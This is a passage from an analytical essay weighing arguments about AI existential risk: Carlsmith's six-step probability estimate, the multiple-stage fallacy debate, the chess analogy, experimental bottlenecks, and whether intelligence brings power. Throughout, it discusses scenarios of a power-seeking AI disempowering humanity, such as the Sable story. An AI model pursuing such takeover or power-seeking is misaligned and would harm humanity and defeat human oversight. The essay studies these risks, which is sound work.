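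He had little trust in the result. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. Low figures throughout gave about 1%, and high figures gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

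Changing only two of the six inputs has a large effect. The next table varies the third step (that safe systems are much harder to build) and the fifth (that the damage grows into permanent loss of power) and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the other four.

| Safe systems much harder to build | Loss of power 10% | Loss of power 40% | Loss of power 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
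| 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

The highest result is 32 times the lowest, and informed people hold views at both ends of these ranges. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, entered his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and later thought 4% was closer. Carlsmith also made a shorter version with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith and Soares differ most on the last step, whether unsafe systems, once in use, would disempower humanity.

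Progress since 2021 has made the first two of the six steps look much more likely, because companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Treating both steps as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of 9.9%. Carlsmith had already raised his own estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

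### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion depends on every step being true. Yudkowsky distrusts estimates of this kind because they can make almost anything look improbable. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

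Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- They forget that each probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they don't change their view of the world enough when they imagine this. A Trump who had already won four stages was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.
- They treat every stage as necessary when there may be a way around some of them.
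- They avoid extreme probabilities. A person who never goes above 80% will give any ten-stage event a chance of 11% or less. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose a company has four safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. But suppose all four fail if the managers are careless and work otherwise, and there is a 50% chance that the managers are careless. Then the chance that all four fail is 50%.

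Silver's forecast is only one example, chosen after Trump had done well. The Alignment Forum's page *multiple stage fallacy* grants that his low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people, and places the clearer mistake in the later stages. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post also disliked the name, because it lets people dismiss an estimate for having several stages without finding anything wrong with it. One commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting project, recalled that the best forecasters there used multi-stage estimates all the time.

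Carlsmith knew about the criticism when he wrote his report, and replied that a shorter argument may only hide its steps and that some conclusions do need many things to be true. In his later exchange with Soares, he used the example of a man who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. Anyone who refused to multiply the probabilities in that case would badly overestimate the chance of all three events happening. Carlsmith advises looking for whatever connects the steps and making it a step of its own. In Silver's case, that would have meant asking how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

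A group of superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 provide a rough test of Yudkowsky's criticism. Their median estimates for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Part of this gap may come from using medians, since the product of a group's medians for each step need not equal the median of its overall estimates. Still, the gap is what we would expect if Yudkowsky is right. It is too small to explain why the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith, though, because even 1% is a fifth of his original 5%.

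### Many routes to disaster, and many to survival

Soares thinks Carlsmith asked for the wrong list. A disjunctive argument is one whose conclusion follows if any one of several routes succeeds, and Soares thinks the argument for catastrophe has this form. Survival is then the outcome that needs many things to go right. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, sorted these things into three groups:

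- **The state of the world.** There has to be some way to use an early, controllable AI system to prevent disaster. A leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
- **The technical work.** Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a highly capable system to study.
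- **The organisation that gets there first.** Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

He put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90%. He realised he might be making Yudkowsky's mistake in reverse, because a world competent enough to manage one of these tasks will probably manage others too. So he did not multiply the items' probabilities together, and accepted that the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He doubted that he was wrong, citing the early American response to Covid, when, by his account, the government banned private testing.

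Sceptics can answer that there are also many routes to survival. Cappelen and colleagues listed four survival stories and accepted a fifth, any one of which would be enough. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith made a similar point about a shorter list of things Soares thought humanity needed. He argued that a research community that isn't especially competent might still succeed if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. The commenter titotal pointed out that Soares's 2022 list rests on the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Someone who doubts this can reject the conclusion even if most of the things on the list go wrong.

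Disjunctive arguments also have their own characteristic error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone who slightly overestimates many separate routes will badly overestimate the total. With *n* independent routes that each have probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%, but it falls to under 10% if each route has a 1% chance. Few people can tell intuitively whether a route has a 1% or a 10% chance. People seldom do this calculation, and instead call the case disjunctive, meaning that any one route would be enough, without giving a number that others could check.

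Both sides describe parts of the same structure, in which there are several routes to catastrophe and each route has several steps. If there are three routes, each with three steps that have a 50% chance, then each route has a 12.5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is 33% if the routes are independent, but only 12.5% if they all depend on the same facts and so succeed or fail together. The total therefore depends on how much the routes have in common. Sudden takeover, gradual loss of control and AI-made weapons all need capable AI, but only the first needs an AI system with hostile plans, so they overlap only in part.

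The routes are also connected because, as Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out, a remedy for one may make another worse. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies keeps them away from terrorists, but it also concentrates power in a few hands. Spreading access widely does the opposite. Detailed scenarios are useful even to people who think each of them improbable, because nobody can find such conflicts by considering "AI risk" in general.

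### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best known attempt to escape this dilemma is Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chess, in which a person can foresee losing without foreseeing the moves. The mathematics supports the comparison. Suppose a game contains forty decisions, each with three reasonable options. It can unfold in about 12 billion billion ways, and anyone who predicts one of them will almost certainly be wrong. But a strong program playing a beginner will win in nearly all the likely ones, so it is safe to predict that the program will win as long as the prediction leaves out every detail of how.

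Past games justify confidence in the chess program. Players are rated on their results, and under the standard formula a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Nobody can calculate such a rating for a superintelligence against humanity, because no such contest has taken place. The analogy shows that a vague prediction can be well founded, but the prediction that a superintelligence would defeat humanity still needs its own support.

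The journalist Timothy Lee doubts that chess is a good model for the real world. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he accepts that AI may well surpass human intelligence and that developers can't reliably train it to be good. He thinks the weakest part of the argument is the claim that superior intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. He argues that chess makes this claim look stronger than it is because both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal pieces. Generals have none of these advantages. A rogue AI would also start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it had to defeat.

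The three differences weaken the analogy to different degrees. Hidden information makes any single contest less predictable, but it doesn't remove the advantage of skill. Although even a much better player loses many hands at poker, in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players whose cards it couldn't see. Complicated rules matter more, because a player who can't calculate what a move will do has to try it and see. Biology and politics may involve many such moves.

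Unequal resources may matter most. Even the best chess program would lose to a competent player if it started without its queen and both rooks. A superior mind can therefore lose if its handicap is large enough, and the analogy gives no way to judge how large that is in the real world. It also leaves out that the weaker side could give its pieces away. In the Sable story, people hand over most of the world's chips because they need Sable's help.

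Lee's most original objection is that a human can get about an even chance against a chess program by running a second copy and playing whatever it recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the best humans, and he expects rival companies to catch up within months. The contest would then be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best AI.

This works in chess because the second copy gains nothing from either side winning. A copy of a system that seeks power might give advice that helps that system. Lee answers that developers can already use new instructions or further training to change how a model behaves, and will probably still be able to give copies different goals. If so, the defenders would have reliable help. But Lee agrees that developers don't know how to reliably give an AI system the goals they want. Rival companies' systems are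 a better hope because they need not share the first system's aims, although similar training methods could give them similar faults.

The defence also depends on the second-best AI being good enough to help. Soares expects small differences in ability to matter a great deal, because a microscopic machine whose design is 90% right may do nothing. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvements before one could cross the Atlantic. If AI also improves gradually, a system slightly behind the leader could still be a useful adviser, but if Soares is right, a lead of a few months could make it useless.

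## Can greater intelligence replace experiment and experience?

Soares's microscopic machine may do nothing if its design is only 90% right. Engineers usually find the remaining faults by building the machine, watching it fail and trying again. Experienced scientists know that many good ideas fail their first test, and they suspect that even a superintelligence would spend much of its time waiting for results.

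What they have in mind is a knowledge bottleneck, a limit on progress that comes from missing observations, experiments or practical experience rather than from a lack of reasoning ability. As an objection to sudden takeover, it has four parts:

1. To overpower humanity quickly, an AI system would need decisive new abilities, such as a new kind of weapon or factories that copy themselves.
2. Those abilities depend on facts that nobody has observed yet, or on skills that nobody can learn without practice.
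3. Reasoning alone cannot supply such facts and skills.
4. Getting them takes time, equipment and contact with the outside world, however intelligent the system is.

If all four are true, a system that became superintelligent overnight would not become dangerous overnight. It might still become dangerous later.

### From thinkism to the Goodhart singularity

In late 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that people can solve any problem if they think about it cleverly enough. He called this belief "thinkism" in a post of the same name on his blog, The Technium. Kelly agreed that machines smarter than people were probably possible and might arrive before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after they did. He was responding to a story in which a new AI system solves protein folding within hours and emails orders to several laboratories.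 Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced machines.

Kelly replied that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every scientific paper ever published, because the papers don't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can run a simulated cell very fast, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

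One part of the story Kelly rejected has since partly come true. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize. It replaces months of laboratory work with a short calculation. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades, so Kelly and his critics can both cite it as evidence for their views.

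In Understanding AI, Timothy Lee supported the objection with an argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's own book. They argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can predict in detail what training will produce. They say evolution is also unpredictable and would probably not produce the peacock's tail if it ran again. Yet their best guess is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing new life forms. Lee points out that living things are also grown. If some grown systems are too complex for any intelligence to predict, an AI system trying to redesign life would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. He thinks wars and elections are unpredictable for the same reason.

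The two claims are in tension, but they don't contradict each other, because predicting what evolution would do if it started again is harder than changing an organism that already exists. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without understanding evolution, but they did it by trial and error over many harvests, which supports Lee's suspicion that a week is too short.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends the objection from facts to skills. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would then quickly become superhuman at everything else. In his view, models get good at what they can practise, and for most tasks they have nothing to practise on. The internet is full of computer code, which is what a model must produce when it programs, but for negotiation or management it mostly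 offers descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

He considers several ways AI might get around the need for real-world experience. A model that learned from fewer examples would still need some, and he thinks many tasks have none. Simulated practice works only if somebody can tell whether the simulation is accurate. On SWE-Bench, a standard programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that improved itself against such tests could get better at passing them without getting better at the work. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose once a new product is on sale.

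Reed has had a similar experience with the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game.

A system might instead be deployed with little knowledge but an extraordinary ability to learn on the job. Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop this ability without testing it on varied real problems. This is the weakest part of his argument, because people learn to drive or negotiate with brains that evolved for neither. A system that could learn as people do might need only modest practice, which it would get if companies were already using it.

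### When thinking is enough

How far reasoning can replace experiment depends on the problem. Nielsen distinguishes three barriers to discovery:

- **The intellectual barrier.** The right idea is hard to find. Even a superintelligence would fail to solve some problems, because being much cleverer than people is still a long way from knowing everything.
- **The resource barrier.** The work needs expensive equipment. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. Intelligence did help them to design better detectors, which probably made the search cheaper.
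- **The experimental barrier.** The answer depends on facts that somebody has to observe.

To show why the experimental barrier exists, Nielsen imagines a scientist who has a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. The scientist might deduce that a molecule like DNA is possible, but could not deduce that human beings contain it, because that depends on how life began and how evolution happened to go. Such historically contingent facts, which could have been different, matter in medicine, psychology and climate science. Biologists are still discovering whole systems in the human body.

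An AI system could read about DNA instead of rediscovering it. It would therefore need experiments only for facts missing from the existing record, and nobody knows how many of those a dangerous new technology would require.

Thought can achieve a lot when people already have an accurate theory that includes the relevant facts. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Its inventors found it by thinking about existing ideas in mathematics and computing. AI systems worked in much the same way to find the weaknesses in widely used encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to find many more phenomena hidden in existing theories, though finding them may be hard. The equations of quantum mechanics should in principle determine how water flows, but as far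 as he knew in 2023, nobody had derived the standard equations of fluid flow from them, despite two decades of active research on water.

Nielsen wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out how to make nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was a clue, because nothing people knew at the time could explain where its energy came from. The mystery was so striking that Isaac Newton had speculated about angels pushing comets into the Sun. Nielsen accepted that very clever minds can sometimes deduce a lot from scant evidence. But the Sun shows only that some enormous source of energy exists. Somebody in 1800 would still have had to discover which atoms split, and then collect enough of the right kind.

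### Limits on prediction

Some predictions are impossible even with a good theory and good data. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially. Forecasts are fairly reliable for a few days, but *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that after about ten days a detailed simulation does worse than a guess based on the local climate.

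Pinball shows how quickly this happens. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. After *n* bounces, the uncertainty is

(uncertainty at the start) × 5ⁿ.

Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the pinball's position by about five, so after twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times, from the size of an atom to the size of a bumper. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about four bounces (log 1,000 ÷ log 5). Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that human brains are chaotic enough to make some important behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence could not control a person precisely for long.

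People can still predict a lot about chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Moscow on a particular day next January, but it will almost certainly be colder than in July. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos can't be enough to stop a superintelligence, since humans carry out ambitious plans in the same chaotic world. Chaos would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Few scientists believe that, since they expect to keep making discoveries.

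Someone can also control a system without predicting it far ahead. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that the more control someone has over events, the less they need long-range forecasts. A skilled pinball player, for example, catches the ball on a flipper and aims again. Another commenter, on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, wrote that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

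Chaos therefore gives good reason to doubt stories in which an AI system foresees every human reaction months ahead, but little reason to doubt that a system could win by adjusting its plan as it went along. Each adjustment, however, requires the system to observe what has happened, so it can't finish the plan faster than events unfold.

### How much faster research could go

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, borrows the economists' concept of marginal returns, the benefit from adding more of one ingredient while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He asks what would run short if intelligence became plentiful, and lists five things:

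- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery take time;
- data, which particle physicists lack however ingenious their theories are;
- the complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones;
- human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits;
- the laws of physics.

He expects these limits to hold AI back considerably at first. Later, AI could get around some of them, for example by finding laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

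Amodei applies this to biology by imagining millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He guesses they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that more than half of biology's progress may come from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and too many would have to work the first time.

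A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl introduced in the 1960s to study faster computers makes this kind of limit exact. Suppose that one part of a job takes up a share *p* of the total time, and that this part becomes *s* times faster while the rest stays the same. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the limit. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. With a car ten times as fast as the horse, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster, not ten. It takes 72 minutes, and even instant travel couldn't reduce it below the hour spent in the shop.

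For research, *p* is the share of time people spend thinking, and they spend the rest on experiments. The table shows how much faster a project becomes.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

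If experiments take up half the time in a research project, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed, and once thinking is already fast, making it another hundred times faster adds little. Amodei's estimate that biology could go ten times faster implies that experiments would take no more than a tenth of the time the whole research process takes now. Waiting for experiments surely takes up more than a tenth of the time in most biology today, so he must also be counting on better or fewer experiments, or on running more of them at once.

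A LessWrong commenter on Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei imagines AI systems much like the best humans, only faster, and gives no reason why progress would stop there. Amodei expected AI to build better AI, but thought other limits would make this matter less than people might imagine.

His estimate also concerns beneficial research, which has to respect human constraints. Researchers need ten years to show that a medicine is safe to take for ten years, and a system trying to hurt people could skip that step. But it might have to work in secret, without the hospitals, suppliers and thousands of willing volunteers that medical research relies on.

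### Getting more from each experiment

Amdahl's formula assumes that only the thinking gets faster. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking also reduces the time spent on experiments. A superintelligence could find the answer in old data, or replace a slow test with a quick one. It could run many rough tests in parallel, or test several things at once and separate the effects afterwards. If it had ten plausible guesses about how something works, it might skip the test by designing a device that would work whichever guess was right.

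Suppose thinking takes up 60% of a project's time and experiments take up 40%. An AI system that did the thinking instantly would make the project 2.5 times faster. If it also cut the time spent on experiments to a quarter, the project would be ten times faster. A large speedup therefore doesn't require eliminating experiments.

Engineers already put more thought into a design when it will be hard to correct later. They release unfinished software because they can easily fix it afterward. They check a space probe repeatedly before launch and fit it with instruments they can control from Earth, because they cannot easily send another. An AI system that could think easily but experiment only slowly would presumably behave more like the builders of space probes.

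Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they worked at least five and a half times as fast in those two years as in the previous eleven. This is good evidence that clever people can speed up slow research. But the researchers took eleven years to reach that speed, and the improvement depended partly on building new machines.

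Their other main example is Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers first tested it against new observations during an eclipse in 1919, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this test. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Isaac Newton's theory could not. They think scientists insist on new observations partly because people, unlike an ideal reasoner, are prone to hindsight bias and wishful thinking. But physics is the most favourable field for this argument. Einstein was improving a very accurate theory, and astronomers had already spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit. Biologists have no comparable theory for calculating what a new organism will do.

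*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, describes discoveries that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw cells through a microscope until the seventeenth century. These examples suggest that knowledge can go unused for a very long time. But they are cases that later generations happened to notice, so they don't show what share of future discoveries could be made from what people already know.

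The reply also describes a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. It takes this as a sign that the right kind of mind can learn a great deal from very little. But the participants had seen Napoleon before and were matching the picture to a memory. Nobody could have drawn his face from those pixels alone. An AI system with a vast memory might also recognise a familiar kind of problem from very little information, but this doesn't help it discover facts that nobody has recorded.

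Parallel experiments have a limit too. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand compounds in the time one laboratory needs to test one, but they still need two years to learn what a compound does to a mouse over two years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the later effect. Somebody usually has to wait the two years at least once to establish that the sign is reliable.

Another reply is that a takeover might require very little new science. The system in the Sable story uses only existing technology until it designs the disease. A real system might not need new biology if it could use weapons, factories and computer networks that people had already built. This reply avoids the objection about missing facts, but not Reed's objection about missing practice. However, AI systems get more practice at conversation and programming than at anything else, and both would be useful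 to a system trying to gain power. This does not establish whether such skills could win it control of resources and physical force.

### Mathematics and laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so if the need for experiments is a real bottleneck, AI should progress much faster there than in biology, and it has. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

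In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI also helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on which Galvanic tests Sable.

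These results weaken an old sceptical claim that AI can only rearrange what people have already thought. The intellectual barrier has proved much lower for AI than most people expected, so sceptics now have to rely more on the other two barriers.

Biology is slower partly because its answers are harder to check. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics with very little computation, so an AI system can produce huge numbers of them and keep the best. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but there are few examples of AI going from a hypothesis to an experiment and then to a better hypothesis.

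At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, for example, researchers connected language models and automated reasoning to a robot scientist called Eve. They gave the system information about the genes and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system identified promising questions, recommended experiments and revised its ideas based on the results. The researchers expect such systems to investigate biology much faster than people can today, but for now to assist scientists rather than replace them. Yeast is a convenient subject because it grows quickly and biologists already know a great deal about it.

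AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of the physical work. Its AI agents search the literature, choose materials, write the code that runs the instruments and change the procedure in response to results. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that in one demonstration the laboratory used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and recover it exactly. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) reports that AutoDNA's DNA synthesis gave yields comparable to those of expert-optimised procedures. When the laboratory ran several procedures together, it finished them 3.2 times faster. This gain is useful but tiny compared with the difference in speed between a computer and a human thinker.

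People still did much of the work. They built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its chemicals, interpreted some results and fixed several equipment failures (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Other automated laboratories now work day and night on subjects from batteries to cancer treatments. Robots run the experiments, and graduate students fix them remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

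AI could also make up for its lack of hands by instructing people. Trials in which laboratory novices work with AI help have had mixed results so far, and those results soon become outdated because companies keep releasing better models. The AutoDNA experiments don't settle the question because, as Turner points out, nobody measured how much such a system would help a novice.

Kelly, Lee and Reed would have predicted the contrast between mathematics and biology, but the permanent difference between the two fields may be smaller than it now appears. AI companies have worked hardest on mathematics and programming because results there are easy to check, and automated laboratories are still new. If the number of such laboratories grows quickly, some of the present gap will turn out to have come from a shortage of equipment, which money can fix, but experiments will still take the time that cells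 and animals need.

### What the bottleneck does to the scenarios

The need to learn from experiments makes the fastest catastrophe scenarios hard to believe. An AI that had only ever existed in a sealed data centre would probably not design working self-copying factories within a week, because it would have no way to find out which parts of its design were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that it would need far fewer experiments than people do, but each round of experiments would still take time, and they have not estimated how many rounds it would need.

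Over longer periods, the bottleneck only delays the danger. Kelly himself expected a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, and Reed thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in fifty years. If Amodei's estimate for biology is roughly right, an AI system could have several decades' worth of new knowledge within a few years. The Sable story already takes three years and could take several more without changing the ending.

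The delay must differ between technologies, and hardly anybody has tried to calculate it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have studied how capable AI may become but not how hard particular inventions are. It recommends choosing one technology, stating how many AI systems there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. The only public example it identifies is a study by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

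Such calculations can show, without any experiment, that a technology is possible. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed on paper that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. No rocket reached space until 1944, after engineers had spent decades on experiments.

The need for experiment and experience matters most in scenarios that depend on an unprecedented invention. It protects less against AI-made weapons if the design uses known science, although the maker would still need practical skill. It offers almost no protection against a gradual loss of control, which requires no new discoveries about nature.

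Reed calls it "great news" that AI would have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the real economy, because a secret leap inside one company would then be unlikely. People would see the systems improve and have more chances to catch the systems' mistakes. But a system that learned to run laboratories, factories and military supply lines this way would already be running them, and its owners might find it very hard to do without.

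## Does intelligence give power over people and resources?

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, and power means the ability to get one's way when others object. An AI system that ran laboratories and factories would know a great deal, but it wouldn't necessarily decide what they made. Most takeover scenarios assume that enough intelligence brings power. Geoffrey Hinton relied on this assumption when he told CNN in 2023 that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Some people reject the scenarios at this step, even though they expect AI to become far more intelligent than they are.

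### Clever people and the people in charge

Timothy Lee, the journalist who doubted the chess analogy, had already argued against Hinton's assumption in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. His main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could be used to make a powerful new weapon, but he couldn't build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and when the bombs were ready, President Truman decided how to use them.

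In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in Understanding AI, Lee notes that Szilard, Enrico Fermi and the codebreaker Alan Turing all helped the Allies win the war, but none of them gained much political power. Lee argues that Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman had no trouble staying in charge of people cleverer than themselves because only governments could enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages on the necessary scale.

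An AI system would start with even less than Szilard had. It would own no land or factories and have no hands. Lee doubts that it could make up for this by persuading people. It might trick some gullible people into sending money, but a takeover would need accomplices who worked for months or years and kept the plan secret from their families. People mostly give that kind of loyalty to friends they have met in person.

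The wartime examples show that a clever individual needs an institution to get anything large done, but they are weaker evidence about a hostile superintelligence. Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win and weren't trying to rule anyone, and the gap in intelligence between Fermi and Roosevelt was surely tiny compared with the gap between humans and AI in these scenarios. Szilard's letter also helped get a government working on his idea. But he didn't control the result, and an AI system planning a takeover would also need that control.

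In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus similarly objects that an AI system that had to act through people would face "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for everything that gets in the way of a plan. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers, and he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight because his informants and spies told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus thinks an AI system would have the same trouble, and that many people would cheat it. Uber and Lyft drivers have already worked together to fool their companies' software into raising prices. During the Covid pandemic, American health authorities had enormous resources and still couldn't get many people to wear masks.

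Friction makes any plan that depends on particular people behaving in particular ways unlikely to work, but it also hinders people defending against a dangerous AI system. A public that ignores advice about masks may also ignore advice to stop using such a system. Elkus grants that his objections don't "decisively refute" the scenarios.

### What made humans dominant

Hinton's remark relies on a comparison with other animals. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and ants, and what happens to those animals now depends largely on humans. Stephen Hawking imagined an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam but has no malice toward the ants.

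Lee doubts that individual intelligence explains this dominance. He imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. The expert would probably starve, or the Neanderthals would kill him, long before he could make a gun. In Lee's view, humans became powerful because their intelligence let them form larger and larger societies, which could support miners, metalworkers and eventually people who build aircraft carriers.

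In slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who could not survive in the Australian interior in the 1860s, although Aboriginal people had lived as hunter-gatherers in Australia for about 60,000 years. Despite their intelligence, the explorers couldn't find water, recognise edible plants or make fishing hooks, because nobody had taught them the skills that any local adolescent had.

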